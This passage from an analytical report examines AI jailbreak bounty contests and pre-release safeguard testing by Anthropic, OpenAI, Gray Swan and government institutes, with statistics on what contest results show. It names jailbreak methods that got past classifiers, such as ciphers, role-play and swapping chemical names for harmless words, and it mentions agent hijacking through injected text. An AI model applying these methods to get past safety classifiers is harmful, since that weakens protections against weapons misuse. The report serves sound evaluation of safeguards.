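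Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. Nearly all of it went to reports of jailbreaks that were not universal, because payment rose with the number of questions answered. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, arguing that one that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. The sliding payments and the detailed scores in the paper partly address his objection, but in its summary for a general audience, Anthropic reported only that nobody had gotten all ten questions answered.

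The prototype would also have been unusable as a product, since it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. After the contest, the researchers took a random tenth of participants' queries and ran them against several versions of the system:

- With no safety training at all, the model gave a passing answer to about 16 per cent of the queries.
- With ordinary safety training, it did so for about 14 per cent.
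- An added input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent.
- Input and output classifiers together cut it to 0.5 per cent.

The rate for the unprotected model is so low because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers, so even a model that did not refuse gave answers that did not address the original questions. An improved version of the classifiers did better than the prototype on the same queries and refused only about 1.74 per cent of traffic. But the participants had aimed those queries at the prototype, so the comparison may not be fully representative, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

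### The open demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic next let anyone attack a later version in a demonstration that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic reports that nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, and that four participants did so on the sixth and seventh.

A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, cleared the levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak borderline universal, partly because he had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play scenarios and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words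 such as "water".

The demonstration opened with no prize money. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000, including rewards for the two successful participants who had won neither prize.

| | Closed contest, 2024 | Open demonstration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A later version of the classifiers |
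| **Subject** | Four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| **Participants** | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| **Estimated effort** | 4,720 hours in two months | 3,700 hours in a week |
| **Questions** | Ten | Eight |
| **Feedback** | One retry after a graded report, for most of the contest | An automated grader throughout |
| **Best result** | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak |

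The figure of 339 participants is probably too low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the total seems to leave out anyone who tried that level and failed.

The open crowd succeeded where the selected one had failed, but too much else changed between the two events to attribute the result to who took part. The later classifiers had to let far more harmless requests through to be practical, which gave attackers more opportunities. Anthropic does not specify exactly which version it used, although the improved chemical-weapons classifiers described in the paper would fit. Participants also learned almost at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, so they could adjust a prompt many times in an evening. These two changes probably explain the result better than the size of the crowd does, since the open participants spent less time in total.

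Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic would also normally investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix any weakness it found, but it did not change the classifiers during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would have more than a week, and all four successes came in the last two days.

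The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions and about 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that better grading would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

### Anthropic's contests since May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic returned to the closed format to test updated classifiers it had not yet deployed. It asked participants to attack them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic started with people from the 2024 group, also accepted new applicants, and ended the contest on 18 May.

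The classifiers were part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that Anthropic expected to need for more capable models. On 22 May, four days after the contest ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only programme to test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. The short gap suggests that the contest was one of the company's last checks on the classifiers, though four days would have left little time to retrain one if a serious report had arrived on the final day.

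Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of participants or the number of jailbreaks they found, so it does not show whether the updated classifiers resisted jailbreaks better than the version that was defeated in February.

The new programme was also meant to cover other safety systems that Anthropic might develop, so its participants may have tested more unreleased safeguards since. According to its rules, by March 2026 it had become a standing contest on biological threats, usually targeting the company's latest product. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, which a closed group of testers cannot cover by itself.

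### OpenAI's biology contests

OpenAI's first contest for universal jailbreaks targeted ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI announced the contest on 17 July 2025, when the product was already in use, and testing began on 29 July. The contest on GPT-5 followed on 16 September and also required that the prompt not set off moderation, which made the task harder but closer to what a customer would face.

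OpenAI's later contest on GPT-5.5 ran until 27 July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI turned it into a standing private programme that began with GPT-5.6. People already accepted for GPT-5.5 did not have to apply again. The announcement does not specify whether GPT-5.6 was on general sale when testing began.

None of the announcements includes a result. OpenAI has not updated them with how many people took part, how long they worked, or whether anyone won. Anthropic updated its post about the February demonstration three days after it ended to say that its safeguard had failed. OpenAI doubled its top reward in July 2026, but this does not show whether anyone had won before, since a company might raise a reward because nobody had claimed it or because earlier winners had shown that the contest was useful.

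The standing programme may be even harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI promises to tell "our researchers" about changes in scope, and those researchers have signed NDAs. By November 2026, OpenAI had released later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but the July announcement does not show which of these models participants have tested.

In March 2026, OpenAI also launched an open programme for safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private contests on particular kinds of harm (OpenAI, 2026). The open programme pays for attacks in which text from a stranger takes control of a user's AI agent, for example to steal the user's data. The attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI has less reason to restrict who can take part, because staff can easily recognise a stolen password or an unwanted purchase, and reports of these attacks contain nothing about weapons.

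The known details of the two companies' contests are as follows.

| Contest | Target | Testing period | Participants | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, 2024 | An unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two months | About 183 active | No universal jailbreak |
| **Anthropic**, open demonstration | A later safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3–10 February 2025 | 339 | One universal jailbreak |
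| **Anthropic**, May 2025 | An unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Until 18 May 2025 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |
| **Anthropic**, standing programme | Claude Opus 4, then later products | From 22 May 2025 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |
| **OpenAI**, ChatGPT agent | A released product | From 29 July 2025 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |
| **OpenAI**, GPT-5 | A released model | From 16 September 2025 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |
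| **OpenAI**, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 and its safeguards | Until 27 July 2026 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |
| **OpenAI**, standing programme | GPT-5.6, then later models | From July 2026 | Not disclosed | None in the announcement |

### Other companies

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google paid for some related findings, such as ways to extract a model's training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had nothing comparable.

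The comparison does not include OpenAI's contest on ChatGPT agent, which opened the same month. It also relies on what companies publish, so it could not have included a private contest whose participants had promised not to mention it.

Since 2024, the bounty platform Bugcrowd has offered its customers private competitions in which selected researchers look for bias in an AI system, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). The customer decides how long the competition lasts and how much access the researchers get. Kucenko, Dennler and He could not establish from public information whether the researchers may publish what they find.

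### Whether a contest has tested an unreleased model

No closed contest with published details clearly targeted an unreleased model. Anthropic's contests of 2024 and May 2025 tested unreleased safeguards on models customers already used, and OpenAI described both of its 2025 targets as deployed.

The nearest exception is an OpenAI programme that lacked only prizes. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute notes, OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to its newest models to look for new risks. The programme gave selected outsiders access to unreleased models, but OpenAI announced no payments.

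There is weaker evidence that open contests have included unreleased models. The security company Gray Swan runs contests on a platform called Arena, and the company's *Test Safety at Scale* states that leading AI companies use Arena to evaluate models before launch. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes, reports that one Gray Swan challenge involved models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

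Gray Swan's page is an advertisement, and neither account names an unreleased model. The participants may not have known whether they were attacking one. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, for example, the models were anonymous. Anonymity would let a company include an unreleased model among several released ones, so that strangers could attack it without learning what it was, though participants might guess if its answers were unusually good.

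Companies have practical reasons to avoid contests on unreleased models. Recruiting and vetting a large group takes weeks, and the model may change several times in that time. A leak would also reveal what the company is about to sell. A safeguard is easier to test separately, because participants can attack it on a model whose abilities are already public. However, the new model may behave differently behind the same safeguard.

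### Section 1542 and the Pentagon's bias bounty

In December 2023, the US Congress told the Defense Department to prepare a bug bounty for the kind of AI model that powers chatbots. The requirement is in section 1542 of the annual defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). The provision came from the Senate, and the House version of the bill had no equivalent, according to DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program*.

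The section required the department's AI office, CDAO, to develop a bounty within 180 days, by 19 June 2024, but only if money was available. The office "may carry out" the bounty but does not have to, so it could meet the requirement by writing a plan and never paying a tester. Under the section, the department can also put a model into use without first holding a bounty on it.

Under another clause, defence contracts should allow for participation in the bounty "as may be appropriate", which leaves officials free to decide that this is inappropriate for any given contract. A firmer requirement could have been the most useful part, because a company that supplies a model to the Pentagon might otherwise refuse to let outsiders attack it.

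The section covers only generative models trained on broad, unlabelled data and adaptable to many tasks. A language model that summarises intelligence reports would count, but a conventional program trained on labelled photographs to recognise tanks probably would not. The section also does not specify whether the bounty should be open or closed.

Section 1544 of the same act is stricter. It requires the department to set up a process for checking whether an AI technology meets its standards for responsible use, and to stop using the technology if repairs fail. It also calls for a plan to make commercial language models available on classified networks where appropriate. A bounty on a model installed there would need cleared participants or a copy outside the network, as in the Pentagon's earlier contests.

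In July 2023, before the law passed, CDAO asked companies to set up a different kind of AI bounty, a *bias bounty*, which pays people to find cases where a system treats groups unfairly. The department announced two such bounties in 2024. In the one Kucenko and colleagues describe, members of the public based in the United States spent about six weeks testing an open-source language model. The department divided $24,000 among three winners and everyone who passed a qualifying stage.

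This was the largest prize pool that Kucenko and colleagues found for a single bias bounty, but it was less than half of what Anthropic paid for the week-long demonstration. The bounty was almost the opposite of a closed contest, since any US resident could enter and anybody could download the model. That made it safe to run, but it could not reveal much about the systems the department uses, which may have different instructions, data and safeguards.

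It is unclear whether CDAO ever opened the bounty section 1542 asked it to design. The office had to brief Congress within a year on the bounties it "considers relevant", so it could have presented the bias bounty as progress. The briefing did not have to be public.

### Government testers

Governments have relied mainly on their own specialists to test AI models before release. These specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, in the United States and at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. AI companies take part voluntarily.

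CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, and its expert team later tested the released system, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The term "pre-deployment testing" can therefore be imprecise, because early access may serve mainly to let testers learn how a product works. OpenAI also describes joint work with government testers on its safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI and the security companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan tested other prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers.

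Staff testers suit an unreleased model better than contestants do. A company can show a small team documents that it would not give to 400 strangers, and the same team can test the next version. Government specialists may also have classified knowledge of weapons, which would help them judge whether an answer is dangerous.

But a small team has fewer ideas than a crowd, so the institutes have turned to open contests. UK AISI sponsored the Gray Swan challenge with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the models in the contest were anonymous. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes, with experts from the British and American institutes as judges. Participants attacked AI agents directly and through material that the agents read, and the organisers added new tasks each week.

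CAISI and UK AISI later helped analyse another of Gray Swan's open contests. According to NIST, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Those models were not necessarily less secure than the prototype that survived Anthropic's 2024 contest, because a participant needed only one successful hijacking, whereas Anthropic's participants had to get ten answers with one technique.

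### Security firms invited into OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI brought in outside security firms to look for flaws in its infrastructure. They included Cathedral Systems, whose role TechRadar reported, and Hacktron. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that his researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and focus on connections between OpenAI's systems and services run by other companies.

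Hacktron had already found flaws through OpenAI's public bounty, so OpenAI could judge the firm by its past reports. Hacktron also gets wider use of OpenAI's most advanced models through a scheme called Daybreak Red. An invited firm can therefore use models whose hacking abilities OpenAI restricts for the public, while ordinary bounty hunters have to find their own tools.

The connections with outside services are a sensible target because a flaw there may be missed if each company expects the other to find it. Testing them may need the other company's consent, and OpenAI's public safety bounty tells participants to follow other companies' terms. Engineers working alongside the testers can arrange consent case by case, which would be hard to do for hundreds of contest participants.

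OpenAI had tested its systems internally beforehand. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used its latest models to find, confirm and fix flaws across the company. In 2016, Katie Moussouris recommended that the Pentagon also test internally first.

The firms' work does not replace the biology contests, because OpenAI could secure its infrastructure perfectly and still have a model with a universal jailbreak.

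### Gray Swan's open arena

Gray Swan has shown that a large open contest on AI models can work. Two Carnegie Mellon professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded the company in 2023. Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024, shortly after Anthropic invited applications for its own. The 631 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models.

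On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched Arena with $300,000 in prizes for people who jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The redesign focuses on AI agents. Gray Swan describes the prize pool as its largest ever and the new platform as easier for people without a technical background (*Latest News*). The company claims more than 23,000 testers, though some may be inactive.

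A contest with open entry can still delay publication. For one contest at the 2025 Def Con hacking conference, Gray Swan used an unlisted web address and asked participants not to share the address or their successful jailbreaks until at least 30 days after the contest ended. Participants who disagreed with the automated grader could appeal to Gray Swan's staff. The 30-day limit and the right to appeal are both more generous than the published terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's contests. The 30-day limit would be riskier in a contest on biological weapons.

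Gray Swan also publishes results for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports by late 2026 and draws on attacks from 19 public contests. In November 2026, the tracker listed a 6.2 per cent chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon would succeed. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 47 per cent chance of at least one success. For chemical weapons, the single-attempt figures were 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

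The public can learn more about current safeguards from these figures than from OpenAI's contest announcements, but the figures cover single breaks, which are much less serious than the universal jailbreaks OpenAI seeks in its contests. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

Gray Swan is also an interested party. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also uses the participants' attacks to train the products it sells, including an automated attacker and a filter for harmful output, so it has a commercial reason to attract as many testers as possible.

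## What a contest's result shows

The number of flaws that testers find depends on how many the system has and how hard they look. Suppose a system has 50 flaws, and each tester independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding any given one. By the crowd-size formula, 20 testers would find about 17 flaws on average, and 80 testers would find about 40. An owner who held the smaller contest one year and the larger one the next might think the system had become much less secure, although it had not changed.

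The rate of new findings is more useful than the total. In this example, the first 20 testers find 17 flaws, but the last 20 of the 80 add only about five. A falling rate suggests that few flaws remain of the kind these testers can find. The organiser should measure the rate per hour worked, not per day, because the daily count also falls when participants lose interest.

Anthropic faced this problem in a private contest on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, in which participants made 2,000 submissions without a success. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company decided to continue the contest as hourly paid work because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged. If it had kept paying only for successes, another month without one might have meant only that people had given up.

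### The rule of three

When nobody succeeds, the organiser can still calculate an upper limit on the chance of success. Suppose each of *n* testers independently has the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak. The probability that all of them fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. If *p* were any higher, at least one tester would have succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

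*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if none of n testers succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. About 183 people were active in Anthropic's 2024 contest on a prototype safeguard, and none found a universal jailbreak. The upper limit is 3/183, or about 1.6 per cent per tester. At that limit, 1,000 comparable attackers would produce about 16 universal jailbreaks.

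This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero. But even a far lower rate could be dangerous. If each tester had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, all 183 would fail about 83 per cent of the time, yet 1,000 attackers with the same chance would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 1,000 attackers had no more than a 5 per cent chance of any success, an organiser would need about 58,000 testers, all of whom failed.

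The limit also depends on which people and which successes the organiser counts. Dividing by all 405 people Anthropic invited would lower it to about 0.7 per cent, but more than half of them hardly tried. Sharma and colleagues left out one apparent success because it came from a programming error outside the classifiers. Counting it would change the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and raise the limit to about 2.6 per cent. This higher limit applies to the whole system, including the classifiers, whereas the limit that excludes the success applies only to the classifiers.

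### How the assumptions affect the limit

The calculation assumes that future attackers have the same mix of abilities as the testers. If only ten of the 183 testers had the skills of a determined professional, the failure of those ten would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent for such people. Attackers less skilled than the selected testers would succeed less often than the limit suggests.

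Time matters in a similar way. Anthropic's active participants spent about 26 hours each. An attacker who spent ten times as long could have up to a 15 per cent chance of success, if every hour were equally productive. The organiser can allow for this by applying the rule to hours instead of people. With 4,720 hours and no success, the limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, or about a month's work for ten people working full-time. If participants spent only 3,242 hours, the low end of the researchers' estimate, the limit would be one per 1,080 hours.

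If the 183 were made up of 61 groups of three, and everyone within a group tried the same things, there would be only 61 independent attempts, and the limit would rise to about 5 per cent. Attackers may not act independently either, and the consequences of that are worse. Participants under an NDA work separately, but attackers may share what they find, and then one success is enough for all 1,000 of them.

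The contest's limit also depends on the system staying the same. The limit is too low if the released system has a looser safeguard than the one tested. It is also too low if a change during the contest opens a new weakness, because only the people who tested the final version count. If half of the 183 people had finished before such a change, the limit for the final version would be about 3.3 per cent.

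Rewards and feedback also affect what a result shows. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned money as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. But most real attackers would lack the participants' graded feedback and description of the safeguard, so they would be less likely to succeed.

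A contest that finds no universal jailbreaks also doesn't rule out danger from partial ones. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapon-making process as a series of steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and would otherwise get partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is then about 0.6 per cent (0.6^10). They present the model as an illustration, and it probably understates the risk from long processes, because someone stuck on one step can try again, look elsewhere or manage with a partial answer.

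### What duplicates show about the flaws that remain

When testers do find flaws, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many are left. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 10 are common to both. The second team found 10 of the first team's 30 flaws, or a third. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the system, its 20 flaws are also about a third of the total:

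30 × 20 / 10 = 60.

The teams know of 40 different flaws (30 + 20 − 10), so about 20 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Duplicates are therefore valuable data, even though they give the organiser nothing new to repair. If the teams had shared only two flaws, the estimate would have been 300 flaws, most of them still unknown. An attacker is also likely to find a flaw that several testers found independently, so the owner should repair it sooner.

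The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. If the system had 60 flaws, chance alone would usually put the overlap between 7 and 13, giving estimates from 86 down to 46. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate because it requires dividing by zero.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each has a 5 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team finds 23 flaws, and about 16.5 are common to both. The formula gives a total of about 32, but the true total is 120. The owner would think two or three flaws remained to be found, when there were about 90.

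If the teams divide up the work, for example with one examining the website and the other the database, they will share few findings and the estimate will instead be too high. The organiser can avoid this by assigning participants to two groups at random and giving both the same scope.

Payment rules can also distort the data. Paying only the first finder discourages people from reporting a flaw they think someone else has already found. A small payment for independent duplicates would encourage them to report it, but the organiser would have to watch for participants who share a finding to get paid for it twice.

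For jailbreaks, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Graders who treat every rewording as a new flaw will find little overlap and estimate that very many jailbreaks remain, while graders who merge all prompts that use the same general idea will estimate far fewer. An organiser should therefore set its rule for duplicates before comparing the groups.

When participants find few real flaws, planted flaws help show how thorough the search was. Suppose the organiser plants ten flaws, and participants find eight of them along with 12 real flaws. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, participants have found about 80 per cent of them, so there are about 15 in all. If participants find eight planted flaws and no real ones, that is much stronger evidence that the system has few real flaws than finding none in a contest without planted flaws. If they miss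 all ten, the owner has learned mainly that the contest was weak.

### Claude Fable 5 before release

Fable 5 is an unusually good case for comparing tests with later events because Anthropic published figures from several tests of the model's hacking safeguards, and outsiders attacked it within days of its release on 9 June 2026. The private contest began before the release, a clear exception to the companies' usual practice of targeting released models.

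Anthropic ran the private contest with Gray Swan, alongside a public one on Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so a failure more likely meant that the safeguards had worked than that the model lacked the skill. It also gave access to UK AISI and several companies, including Trajectory Labs.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
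|---|---|---|---|
| **Private contest** | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| **Public contest** | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for specific tasks |
| **UK AISI** | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| **Trajectory Labs** | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One difficult task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
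| **Anthropic's automated attacker** | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), made the contest evidence sound stronger than it was. It cited "over 1,000 hours" of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. The system card puts the effort at roughly 1,000 hours and attributes it to the public contest, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. Part of the safeguard reads a model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train that part separately for each model. The Opus 4.8 result is therefore useful but indirect evidence about Fable 5.

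By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent per hour on the chance of finding one. At that limit, someone working full-time for two weeks could have about a 21 per cent chance of success. The number of attempts is less helpful because participants made 100,000 in those 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds on average, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. Anthropic does not give the number of entrants, so readers cannot calculate a limit per person.

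Anthropic also acknowledges that contest participants could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The company's automated attacker could go back, but it still completed only 5 per cent of tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. This makes the restriction on going back less worrying, although other attackers might use better methods.

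AISI's early success does not necessarily contradict the private contest's result of zero. Its testers first got answers to single questions about hacking, whereas contestants had to make the model complete a whole task. AISI later got the model to complete several steps of some tasks, but could not reliably get it to finish long ones. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody could break them.

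### Claude Fable 5 after release

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and their report led to the model's withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

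Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same code. It argued that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting the model back on sale. But Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed the report, also said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

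Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public has heard mainly the company's side. The accounts differ over how much the government knew. Anthropic understood that officials had received one possible jailbreak, whereas CNAS reported findings from Amazon and several other companies.

The Amazon finding shows that the government could learn little about narrower failures from the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak before the release, though it does not disprove that claim. Anthropic had looked mainly for ways to make the model carry out attacks, while officials reacted to a bypass that produced less dangerous work. An organiser should therefore explain what counted as a success in its contest and what it ignored.

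Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. It restored access the next day.

Public claims of a jailbreak need checking as well. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a user could still mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's. Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, and outsiders would need the full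 record to check its conclusion.

### Universal jailbreaks in other models

Government experts have been much more successful than contest participants. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report covers two years of testing and came out on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025), so it does not include the tests of Fable 5.

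AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known technique, but more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. The increase shows real progress, but seven hours is still less than one working day, whereas participants in Anthropic's 2024 contest spent thousands of hours without success.

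The gap does not mean that contest participants were hundreds of times less able. AISI does not name the two systems, and both may have been unlike Anthropic's 2024 prototype, which refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. AISI also defines a universal jailbreak differently, as one that works across a range of harmful requests, which may be a looser test than Anthropic's ten questions. It warns that its compliance figures do not measure whether an answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

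Barton-Cooper and Gleave report more recent failures. They write that researchers found a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They also write that research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Some of these combinations may exploit the same weakness, so the companies may need to make fewer separate repairs than the count suggests.

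OpenAI was running a private contest on GPT-5.6 at about the same time, but on biological misuse. The cyberattack finding therefore shows that a model can have a serious weakness outside a contest's subject, but it does not show that the contest's participants missed anything.

### A minimum public report

An organiser can publish enough for outsiders to judge a contest without revealing a prompt, a harmful answer or the location of a flaw. Seven numbers would give readers most of what they need. The table compares them with what Anthropic published in its accounts of the 2024 contest and the two Fable 5 contests.

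| Figure | What it is for | 2024 contest | Fable 5 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrants**, invited and active | Calculating a limit per person | 405 and about 183 | Not given |
| **Hours worked** | Comparing effort | About 4,720 | About 1,000 in public; not given in private |
| **Attempts or reports** | Showing how much people tried | 113 reports | About 100,000 in public; 2,000 in private |
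| **Duplicates** | Estimating what remains | Not in the main results | Not given |
| **Number of findings by severity** | Separating minor flaws from serious ones | Questions answered, at two levels of detail | Two narrow jailbreaks in public; none in private |
| **Time to repair** | Showing how long users were exposed | Not in the main results | Not given |
| **Version tested** | Deciding whether the result still applies | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

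The 2024 account is more complete, mainly because it gives the number of active people and estimates their hours with a margin of error. Among the government contests, DARPA's account of its 2020 processor contest comes closest to this standard. It gives the number of participants, their hours, the severity of the ten vulnerabilities and some information about repairs. The accounts of the Pentagon's first internal contest and OpenAI's biology contests fall far short of the standard.

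The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish would be a large improvement, but they also need to include testing effort. Otherwise, a company that invites many testers could look worse than one that invites almost none.

Some figures could help an attacker if published too early. If the organiser reports an unrepaired critical flaw in a named version, attackers learn where to look, so the organiser should wait for the repair or a fixed deadline before publishing. For a military network, even an old count may help an enemy decide which system to attack. The owner could give the full figures to an inspector general or a legislative committee and publish only the effort and the proportion of flaws it has repaired.

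Organisers should also commit to publishing the result before they know what it is. If each contest has a 50 per cent chance of finding nothing, a company that runs five has a 97 per cent chance of at least one clean result to advertise. It could prevent the suspicion that it publishes only clean results by announcing each contest in advance, with the version to be tested, the definition of success and a date for publishing the figures. OpenAI already announces its biology contests, so outsiders at least know which results are missing.
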